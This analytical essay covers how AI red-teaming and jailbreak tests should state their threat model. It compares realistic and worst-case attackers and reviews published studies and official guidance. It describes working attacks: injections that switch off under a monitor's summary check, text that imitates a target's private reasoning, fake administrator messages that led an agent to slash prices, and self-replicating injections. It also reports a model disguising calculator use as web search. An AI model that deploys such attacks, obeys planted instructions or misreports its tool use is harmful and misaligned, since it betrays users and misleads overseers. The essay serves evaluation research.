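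Transluce, the non-profit lab that trained the investigator agents described earlier, has a method that gives a guarantee about rates, but only for one prompt at a time. Its entry on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, describes a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written description. The lab calls this the propensity bound, or PRBO, and uses it to train agents that look for realistic prompts.

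The bound helps when the behaviour is so rare that an agent would almost never see a success to learn from. According to *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), which reuses the method, the program draws a reply y to prompt x from a proposal model that misbehaves more readily than the target. It then scores the reply and corrects for how much less likely the target was to write it. In symbols, the reward is

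S(x, y) + ln p_M(y | x) − ln q(y | x)

where S is the judge's score, p_M gives the target's probabilities and q the proposal's. If S is the logarithm of a score s between 0 and 1, the average reward can never exceed the logarithm of the target's own average score. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

ln E_p[s] = ln E_q[ s · p_M/q ] ≥ E_q[ ln s + ln p_M − ln q ]

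For example, suppose the target gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 replies to a prompt, and the advice always takes one of ten equally likely wordings, each of which scores 1. A proposal model that writes all ten equally often gives a lower bound of exactly 1 in 1,000. A proposal model that writes only one of them gives 1 in 10,000, which is a valid lower bound but only a tenth of the actual rate.

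*3b1b Talent* reports that the search found some models encouraging self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann acknowledges that these techniques do not measure how often anybody sends such prompts, and suggests measuring behaviour on real users' data or building realistic simulated users. *Oversight Assistants*, a post by a co-founder of the lab, lists the bound among methods for finding out what could have happened, separately from those for finding out what did.

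### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can use its own traffic as the reference distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so the company can see how accurate its forecasts were.

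OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

The study also compared these forecasts with results from a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI uses for safety testing. OpenAI had selected these prompts from real traffic because they had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give, and their results no longer tracked the rate of misbehaviour in the population of prompts they came from.

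For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were only about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many of the rates hardly changed. The largest error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool but presents this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

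Changes in what users sent explain little of that error. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the results still differed from those in production, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real system closely enough. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So the population of ordinary prompts seems to have been fairly stable from one release to the next.

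Even old, public conversations worked tolerably well. Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 gave estimates that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who cannot see a company's traffic.

None of this shows that the attackers in the traffic are equally stable. Replaying a conversation assumes that the user would have sent the same messages to the new model. But attackers can reword a request that stops working, so a simulation could show an attack failing when its users would soon replace it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single turn may miss how users and models adapt to each other. In their early experiments, though, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

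The sample also excludes places where attackers might be: temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and everyone who has opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Most of these exclusions have good privacy or practical reasons, but a careful criminal would probably prefer to use a temporary chat or opt out.

The other difficulty is measuring rare failures. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, or 5 in a million. The failures in the example of users and attackers occur at a rate of 1.1 in a million. A test would need about 2.7 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 90 million to see a hundred. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red teaming and other adversarial tests.

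Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. In the example, replaying 10,000 attacks would produce about 100 failures, enough to put the attackers' success rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Multiplying that rate by the attackers' 0.01% share of traffic gives their contribution to the overall failure rate, using 10,000 conversations instead of 90 million.

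But this estimate depends on knowing that attacks make up 0.01% of queries, and measuring that share requires recognising attacks in ordinary traffic. If the company's software spotted only half of them and its sample of the remaining traffic happened to contain none of the attacks it missed, the company would estimate 6 failures in 10 million queries instead of 11.

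## Whether to test realistic attackers or the strongest ones

A company that doesn't know what share of its traffic comes from attackers still has to decide which attackers to test against. It could imitate the ones it expects, or build the strongest attacker it can and see whether the model resists the attacks. Image recognition researchers argued over the same choice for years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot.

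### Small changes to pixels

Around 2013, researchers found that they could make a good image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Most of the work on defences that followed used the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the test set and may add any change δ whose size stays below a limit ε:

‖δ‖ < ε

Under one common measure of size, no pixel may change by more than ε. Anyone can check whether an attack obeys this rule, so hundreds of results became easy to compare.

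In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an undetectable change, and found no convincing example. A person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to fool a copyright detector, because viewers don't mind the cropping. According to the paper, the researchers who introduced the rule that changes must be undetectable meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

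Defences designed for attacks that obeyed the pixel limit did not work well against other attacks. The best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had survived many attacks within the limit. But when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit legible, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and it took a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model.

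In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the rule that limits attackers to tiny changes, though they call it "highly limited" and agree that it doesn't match real threats. They argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, so failing the test is informative even if passing it is not. The two papers agree that a test's purpose should determine its method, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both.

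Carlini and colleagues' defence of the pixel limit partly applies to perplexity limits on jailbreak prompts. A model that fails against fluent prompts is unsafe against anyone who can write them, but one that resists them may still comply with a request written in cipher.

### The case for realistic attackers

The argument for imitating real attackers has three premises:

1. Attackers put in limited effort.
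2. Future attackers will resemble the ones people have already seen.
3. The expected harm from a kind of attack depends on how often it happens.

Conclusion: testers should imitate the attackers who turn up, in roughly the proportions in which they turn up.

The best evidence for limited effort comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Gradients are the calculations that a white-box search such as GCG uses to choose its changes. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They also obtained about 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not confidently classify in one month. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at a few of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades.

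Skilled people can also do well without an optimiser. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their own expertise and needed 320 and 608 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, so defenders should account for cost in their threat models, including the cost of skilled labour.

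However, the phishing sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. A well-optimised page would presumably have looked harmless and never reached the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. An attacker can also run a powerful search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that such an attacker could follow much the same procedure as GCG but pick the changes at random. In the perplexity experiments described earlier, a random search did better than GCG. Running an attack is also getting cheaper, as the $9 letter-scrambling attack on GPT-4o showed.

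The best evidence on the second premise comes from the part of Creo and colleagues' study that follows WildChat conversations over time. In June 2023 the chatbot's replies became noticeably less toxic, which the researchers attribute to model updates, but users' messages hardly changed in toxicity or complexity over the whole period. If attackers always escalated when defences improved, one might expect their messages to have become more elaborate.

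But most of the people in that data were probably not determined attackers, since the study labels conversations by toxicity. The researchers call the situation a "fragile equilibrium", which could end if experts devised more sophisticated jailbreaks and ordinary people copied them.

The third premise is easiest to assess with a calculation. Suppose that hardening a model against attacks causes c extra errors per 100 ordinary inputs and prevents s errors per 100 attacks. If all errors are equally bad, hardening is worthwhile only when the attackers' share of inputs exceeds

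c / (c + s)

With 5 extra errors and 65 prevented ones, the break-even share of attack inputs is 5/70, or 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers with this break-even point. A company that received one attack in every 10,000 inputs would do better not to use the more attack-resistant classifier.

Errors are rarely equally bad, though. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people a year bad tax advice that costs each of them $20, and also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause $100 billion of damage. The bad advice costs $20 million a year, and the possible disaster costs $100 million a year on average, although it will probably never happen. Weighting each failure by its severity accounts for this difference, but then someone has to estimate the 1 in 1,000, and they can't get that number from a record of past attackers with no disasters in it.

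The frequency of an attack can also change. A prompt that nobody has ever sent can become common within a week of its discovery. In a passage of the 2018 paper that gives his own view, Goodfellow argues that the share of possible inputs that cause errors usually matters less for security than whether the errors are easy to find and repeat.

### The case for the strongest attackers

The opposing argument also has three premises:

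1. A single success can cause unacceptable harm.
2. People copy prompts that work.
3. Attackers change their methods when defences change.

Conclusion: testers should look for the strongest attack that the threat model allows, whether or not anyone has used it.

Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it quickly. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), light snow that an optimiser added to photographs exposed more of a classifier's weaknesses than heavy snow added at random.

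Testing against the strongest attackers may tell a developer little about which model to release. Apruzzese and colleagues take it as a basic principle of security that any attack will succeed given enough resources. If so, every model will fail a test that sets no limit on the attacker's resources. A successful attack may also matter less than it seems if the attacker has an easier route to the same end. For example, making a chatbot refuse a question does little good if a search engine answers it.

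The strongest attackers are relevant to ordinary ones because jailbreaks can be copied. Someone who could never have written a jailbreak can paste one, as the spread of DAN across forums showed, so the effort that matters is that of whoever finds the prompt first. Some attacks can also spread without a person copying them. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one of its attack searches had found planted instructions that AI agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI saw this only in simulations.

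However, a copied prompt often stops working when the target changes. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an early version of that attack search against nine models and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, because the attacker had learned to exploit each model's particular weaknesses. A developer can also collect a popular prompt as easily as an attacker can, and train the next model to refuse it.

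### Twelve defences, tested again

The best evidence that attackers can adapt to new defences comes from Nasr and colleagues. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original evaluations. They chose a general attack method for each defence and adapted it to that defence. This raised the ASR above 90% for most of the 12.

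Two of the defences, which add instructions or markers to the prompt, had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. An adapted search raised this to over 95% for both. For a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks still succeeded 71% of the time against the most resistant of four detectors. The researchers didn't test every defence in the same way, so these figures don't show which is best.

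Searches sometimes beat a defence without any information about it. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. A search with no information about this check had an attack success rate of 76%. When the researchers gave the search full details of the defence, it began planting instructions that switched off during a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

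Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants were not told whether a defence was in place, but between them they beat every challenge. The researchers compared them with the automated search on a subset of scenarios, where the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. This compares one program with the best result from a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search.

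*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with full access to the model as a conservative estimate of its robustness to attackers who know less, since they should not do better. That holds only if the test finds the best attack that full access allows. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a model appears safer against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one, and treat it as a sign that the search got stuck. Nasr and colleagues report that gradient methods, which need the most access, are still unreliable on language models. A tester who wants the strongest attacker therefore can't just pick the one with the most access, and probably has to include human attackers.

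The study is weaker evidence about how well a defence would work in a product. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since these block some unsophisticated attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common. A defence with an ASR of 95% in the study could still stop most of the people who try to get past it.

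### GPT-Red and its rules

Most attack searches don't specify which attacker they represent. GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI described in July 2026, has a written threat model and a way of enforcing it. OpenAI trained it to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. The target is usually an agent doing a task for a user, such as searching the web or editing code, and GPT-Red tries to make it do something else, such as leak a password.

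Wallace and colleagues set these rules:

- GPT-Red may change a single tool response, such as one search result or email, or else a small set of files without special privileges.
- It may not touch privileged material, such as the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for the agent.
- It may try out its attacks on the target only a limited number of times.
- An attack that breaks the rules earns zero reward, even if it works.

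Ordinary programs and language models check each attack, sometimes including its length and format. These rules describe something that people can do, unlike the pixel limit. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email that an agent might read, but few people can rewrite the agent's own instructions.

Training used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of its main models. The attacker and a group of defenders learned at the same time. In a smaller run that the researchers examined closely, the attacker's success rate against a defender fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current trick, then recovered as the attacker found another. This supports the premise that attackers adapt, at least when the attacker is a program trained only to attack.

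To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers used scenarios from a public 2025 prompt injection contest. They removed the text a human contestant had planted and had a model write a replacement. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, did about as well as the contestants on average when it wrote one attack without practice. It did better when it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did best, well ahead of the contestants.

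This result is compatible with the contest in which people beat the search. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone in a crowd could solve each scenario, whereas Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates and used a newer, specially trained attacker. The scenarios were also fixed in advance, and the researchers caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

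GPT-Red also worked outside a simulation. An AI agent in OpenAI's office ran a vending machine, talked to customers and set prices. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used fake data to make the message seem to come from a trusted administrator, a trick that a human scammer could easily have thought of.

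OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and tested it in several ways.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human attacks recorded in the 2025 contest | 0% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the same kind of scenario | Under 4% |
| Held-out attacks and tasks, chosen to be hard | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |

The contestants wrote the recorded attacks for older models, so the 0% mainly shows that old attacks no longer work. The new attacks give a better idea of what a capable attacker could do now. Wallace and colleagues say the new attacks' success rate is higher than real attackers would achieve, because the test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products. But the rate could be too low, since GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same program that tested it, and an equally strong attacker with a different style might do better. The last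 row is the hardest to relate to any attacker, because the researchers built some of those sets by keeping the attacks that had worked best before.

### Where GPT-Red exceeds a real attacker

Readers can also use the written rules to compare GPT-Red's means with a real attacker's. The largest difference is probably the feedback each gets from a failed attempt. GPT-Red often receives the probabilities of the tokens in the target's output, so it can compare how close different failed attacks came to working. It sometimes receives a record of everything the target did after reading the attack, and it can get comments from judge models. Someone who hides instructions on a web page usually gets none of this feedback, and may not learn that an attack worked until a stolen password arrives.

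Such a person could rent the same model, build a copy of the agent and practise in private, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. They would see the target's replies but not necessarily the probabilities. A test that gave GPT-Red only the text of the replies would represent a much larger group of attackers, and the difference between the two success rates would show how much the probabilities help.

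GPT-Red also typically sees the user's latest message before it writes the attack, and OpenAI places the attack where the target will read it. The owner of a malicious web page has to write a single text for all visitors, without knowing what they will ask their agents or whether any agent will come. GPT-Red has less of an advantage over an attacker who picks one company and studies how its agent works.

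*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house. Few outsiders could afford to train an equivalent, but they may not need one to find the same attacks. Another research group independently discovered one of GPT-Red's most effective tricks at around the same time. The trick is to plant text that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. In one set of tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of such attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

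In other ways GPT-Red has less freedom than a real attacker. A criminal could plant text in several emails at once, or find a way into the privileged files. When GPT-Red practises jailbreaks, which were a smaller part of its training, the checks reject any attack that doesn't resemble a plausible user conversation. This naturalness prior would probably exclude most of the ciphers that paid experts use. GPT-Red therefore represents an attacker who is much better informed than most real ones but more restricted in what they may send. Its successes may exaggerate the danger from an ordinary criminal, and when it fails, that is weak evidence of safety against attacks that break its rules.

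### Choosing a test for a decision

When the possible harm is severe and irreversible, such as help with a biological weapon, the developer should test against the strongest attackers it can find. The premise that one successful attack can be enough is most convincing in these cases, and records of past attackers are least useful. The test should allow any input that the real system would accept, tell the attackers about the defences, and include skilled people as well as programs. A confirmed success is a good reason to delay a release or add another safeguard, even if no known criminal could have found the prompt, because a criminal could still copy it. If the search finds nothing, the developer should be reassured only to the extent that the search was thorough.

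For frequent, minor harms, such as insults or bad advice, a test should use prompts like the ones people send. No single failure matters much, so the total harm depends on how often the model fails. A prompt that only a supercomputer could find adds almost no harm until people start to share it, and the developer can watch for that after release and then repeat the test. The break-even calculation also applies here, since a model that resists every attack by refusing many harmless requests may do more damage than the attacks would have done.

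To compare two models, a tester should use the same requests, judge, access and budget for both, but let the search adapt to each model separately. Replaying attacks found on one model would make the other look safer than it is, because many attacks that work on one model fail on another. The budget must also allow the models' results to differ. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success on one model and a 0.1% chance on the other, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63% for the first and 10% for the second. With 10,000 attempts, it is over 99.9% for both.

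| Attempts per request | ASR, first model | ASR, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99% |

A buyer who worries about casual misuse should prefer the second model, which is ten times as safe on a single attempt. Against an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts, the choice of model hardly matters, and the buyer would do better to limit the number of attempts.

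## How a safety claim should state its adversary

The buyer in that example can choose between the two models only if the report gives the number of attempts used to measure each rate. An ASR of 63% could describe the first model after 100 attempts or the second after about 1,000.

Many other features of a test can change its result while the model stays the same. A feature belongs in the report if changing it could lead a reader to a different decision about the model. Twelve features meet that standard.

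| Feature | What to state | What a reader can't interpret without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The requests, and which responses the developer forbids | "Harmful", which could mean insults or weapons |
| Access | Text replies, token probabilities or the model's parameters | Whether an ordinary customer could carry out the attack |
| Knowledge of defences | What the attacker knew, and whether the search adapted to it | Whether a defence will last once attackers study it |
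| Budget | Attempts per request, computing power, hours of skilled work | Any comparison between two rates |
| Stopping rule | When the search gives up on a request | "We found no attack" |
| Reference model and penalty weight | Which model scores the prompts, and the value of λ or its equivalent | "Natural" or "realistic" attacks |
| Filter | Its threshold, and how much ordinary text it rejects | Whether the excluded attacks would fail against a real product |
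| Seed pool | Where the starting prompts came from, and how many are near-copies | "Diverse" attacks |
| Attacker instructions | The text, or a description of it | Which harms the test looked for |
| Languages | Those of the requests and of the attacks | Any claim about users in general |
| Turns | Messages per conversation, and whether an attack can span several conversations | Safety "in conversation" |
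| Judge | The model or people, their criteria and their error rates | Every percentage in the report |

The report also has to identify the system under test, including its system prompt. Boreiko and colleagues gave all ten of their models the safety prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2. With that prompt, Gemma-7b often began to comply with a request and then refused, a behaviour they didn't see when the prompt was absent.

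Their experiments also show that a success rate can mislead when the budget isn't stated. They adapted PRS, the random token search, to two filters on Llama2-7b, one based on counts of token pairs and the other on the target's own perplexity. PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against each filter, but it used a median of about 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations against the first and 23 × 10¹⁶ against the second. A tester with ample computing power would rate the filters as equally good, while one who stopped every search at 10 × 10¹⁶ operations would probably rate the second as much safer.

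A stopping rule can make a result depend on the tester's equipment. BEAST, an attack that builds a suffix token by token, normally stops after one minute, so the same attack gets further on a faster processor. Boreiko and colleagues replaced this rule because it made BEAST impossible to compare with the other attacks.

A safety claim should state the judge's instructions as well as its name. The same researchers labelled 2,000 responses by hand and compared several automated judges with those labels. Llama3-70B missed 42% of the harmful responses when it used the instructions from a standard benchmark, and 6% when it used instructions that listed the kinds of harm to look for. The share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged rose from 3% to 10%. If half of a model's responses were harmful, this judge would label 30.5% of them all harmful with the first set of instructions and 52% with the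 second.

The three-prompt example showed that the penalty weight matters as much as the reference model. A report should give this weight, λ, and state whether the penalty is a search aid, a limit on the attacker, or a model of a population.

A low success rate for some kind of harm means little unless the reader knows that the attacker had instructions to look for it. Feffer and colleagues slightly overstate this when they call a success rate uninterpretable without the attacker's instructions, since even one successful attack proves that a fault exists.

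### What official guidance asks about attackers

Official guidance covers the first few rows of the table much better than the rest. The most detailed advice is in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft for public comment. It recommends that developers write threat profiles before they train a model. Each one describes the attacker, the malicious task, how the attacker would use the model and how this would cause harm. One capability may need several profiles, since a criminal group and a government would use an automated search for software flaws in different ways.

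The draft recommends that the developer record each red-team exercise's goal, the team's expertise and resources, its level of access, the time it had, and anything it didn't know about the safeguards. It also recommends testing several levels of access to find the lowest one at which the team succeeds. This would be more informative than a success rate at a single level, because it separates attacks any customer could carry out from those that need the model's parameters.

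The U.S. AI Safety Institute also wants developers to compare the red team with the attacker it represents and to make up for any shortfall. If a team has 80 hours and the real attacker would have 2,000, the developer might give the team extra access or an easier task. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much extra access would make up for the missing 1,920 hours. The report would have to describe both the shortfall and the adjustment.

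The draft is weaker on what the attackers write. For tests of a model's capabilities, the draft's documentation list includes the prompts, the settings and the model that grades the answers, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The list for red-teaming safeguards includes none of these. A developer could follow it exactly without revealing whether the red team wrote its prompts in cipher or in ordinary sentences.

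The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the AI Act. It requires more detail about thieves than about jailbreakers. To protect a model from theft, a developer must specify which threat actors its security is meant to stop, including outsiders and insiders. Safeguards against misuse only have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the measure that sets this standard doesn't require the developer to specify the attackers.

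An appendix to the chapter partly makes up for this. It requires developers to test a model using testers at least as skilled at drawing out its abilities as relevant misusers would be, and developers can hardly do that without deciding who those misusers are. Developers must also tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each evaluation, and what access and resources the testers had.

The closest the code comes to requiring a description of the prompt distribution is requiring at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one attack in ten uses a cipher, five samples have a 41% chance of including one, and 50 samples have a 99.5% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and for jailbreak tests it probably should. Even a large sample would leave out attacks the search could not generate, so the office would also need to know about the search's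 filters and seed pools.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* focuses on the claim a developer wants to make. The first of its five steps is to turn a company's policies into requirements for its safeguards. For example, safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. As written, this requirement covers every user, so no finite test could establish that it is met. The institute adds that it is valuable to name the threat actors and any assumptions, which would make the requirement testable.

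The next steps are to describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. These can imply very different attackers, since a red team can adapt to a new safeguard, unlike a dataset. In its summary, the institute doesn't ask developers to say which population of prompts each kind of evidence represents, although a careful developer could include this among the assumptions.

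The gap matters most when someone uses a test result to calculate risk. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could do this. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) A red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer uses this estimate in a model of how much the AI assistant would help people cause harm.

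An effort estimate is more useful than a success rate alone because effort relates directly to how many people would keep trying long enough to succeed. But the estimate depends on what the red team tried. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 100 of them would keep trying for ten hours, and five would keep trying for 100 hours. If the red team needs 100 hours to jailbreak the model, that suggests about five people will succeed. But if the team wrote only persona scripts, and a cipher would have worked after ten hours, the number is closer to 100.

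Newer guidance on automated testing doesn't fill the gap. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. Some of its general advice would still help. It says that evaluators who improve their prompts over several rounds should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also says that evaluators comparing models should grade all answers the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Both rules suit attack searches because a search improves prompts automatically.

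*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on implicit assumptions and confuse different notions of performance. A jailbreak test involves all the assumptions of an ordinary benchmark, plus assumptions about the attacker.

### What laboratories disclose

Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming exercises and methods and found that some researchers and companies published their full prompts, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

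The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reporting with the European code's rule on matching the skill of misusers. According to one entry, a developer varied the limits on a model's output in cybersecurity tests and reported results for weapons-related tests as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. These figures measure what a model can do when it cooperates, but a jailbreak result also needs to state the number of attempts.

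System cards, the documents companies publish about the safety of new models, also show why the goal has to be explicit. Anthropic writes in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that Fable 5.1's safeguards are designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except that Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A response that counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5 can therefore be permitted behaviour in Fable 5.1.

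Suppose a test has 100 requests, 30 of which ask for vulnerabilities in source code. An attack on the old model succeeds with 20 of those 30 and with 10 of the other 70, so its success rate is 30%. The new model answers all 30, which are now permitted, and behaves exactly as before on the rest. The success rate falls to 14% if the tester removes the 30 permitted requests and rises to 40% if the tester forgets to. Neither change means the safeguards became easier or harder to break.

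Even a single jailbreak can be hard to interpret without an agreed criterion for success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak. In such a dispute, both sides may agree on what the model wrote and disagree only on whether it counts as a jailbreak. If the developer publishes its criterion before launch, outsiders can use it to settle the dispute.

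Laboratories can disclose much more, as their research papers show. OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red includes a written threat model. Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini gives success rates before and after each attack was adapted to each defence. It also gives the share of harmless text that its perplexity filter flags and lists the languages the team translated its attacks into. The Anthropic team's catalogue of 28 jailbreaks records whether each came from a bounty hunter, a red-teaming organisation or a public source.

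The three papers differ in which features they emphasise, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Laboratory and test | Attacker's goal | Where the attacks came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Make an agent act against its user, for instance by leaking a password | A model trained to attack, and a public contest |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Obtain the user's passport number | Search programs, some writing sentences and some random tokens |
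| Anthropic, three protected models | Get harmful biology prompts past a classifier | Mostly paid experts, with some from papers and public posts |

OpenAI's 0% on recorded contest attacks and Anthropic's 100% for its most effective jailbreak on one model are both accurate, but comparing them would not show which company's models are safer, because the tests involved different goals, attackers and defences.

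### Rewriting an overbroad claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model resists 98% of jailbreaks. Boreiko and colleagues' results for Llama2-7b could support this statement and four others. The table gives each attack's success rate after the researchers adapted it to their filter for unusual text.

| Attack | Success rate | What the developer could announce |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolves readable text) | 0% | "Resists 100% of jailbreaks" |
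| PAIR (rewrites the request in sentences) | 2% | "Resists 98% of jailbreaks" |
| BEAST (builds a suffix token by token) | 5% | "Resists 95% of jailbreaks" |
| GCG (swaps tokens using the model's parameters) | 24% | "Resists 76% of jailbreaks" |
| PRS (swaps tokens at random, inside a template) | 63% | "Resists 37% of jailbreaks" |

The average of the five rates is about 19%, but it doesn't correspond to any attacker. Adding another weak attack to the list would lower it.

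A bounded version of the claim could read:

> Llama2-7b, with Meta's safety prompt, received 300 harmful English requests from HarmBench, each in a single message. Attack prompts had to pass a filter designed to accept 99.9% of ordinary text. An attacker model that rewrote the requests in sentences obtained harmful responses to 2% of them. A random token search that accounted for the filter and had access to the model's output probabilities obtained harmful responses to 63%, or 82% when there was no filter. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 18% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. The test did not cover longer conversations or other languages.

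This is far longer than the original, but it shows that the 98% depends on an attacker who only rewrites requests in sentences. It also shows that the other 2% is only six of 300 requests. If the 300 were a random sample of similar requests, the true rate for that attacker could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%.

The judge's errors can be larger than this. If its error rates were the same for every attack, one could estimate the true rate as

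(measured rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

For the token search this gives (0.63 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.18 − 0.04), or about 76%, so the published 63% may well be too low. For the rewriting attack the formula gives an impossible negative rate. The judge must have raised fewer false alarms on those responses than in the check, but some or all of the six successes could still be mistakes. Someone would have to read the six responses to find out.

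The claim still leaves out some of the listed features, such as the attacks' different stopping rules and the model that wrote PAIR's prompts. A technical appendix could give these details, along with the judge's instructions and how much compute each attack used.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Publishing some of these features could help an attacker. A successful prompt would, and a statement that the test left out ciphers might, since it suggests something to try. Other features, such as the judge's error rates or the number of attempts, would barely help. The threshold of a deployed filter falls in between, although an attacker who can see when the filter blocks a message may be able to estimate it anyway.

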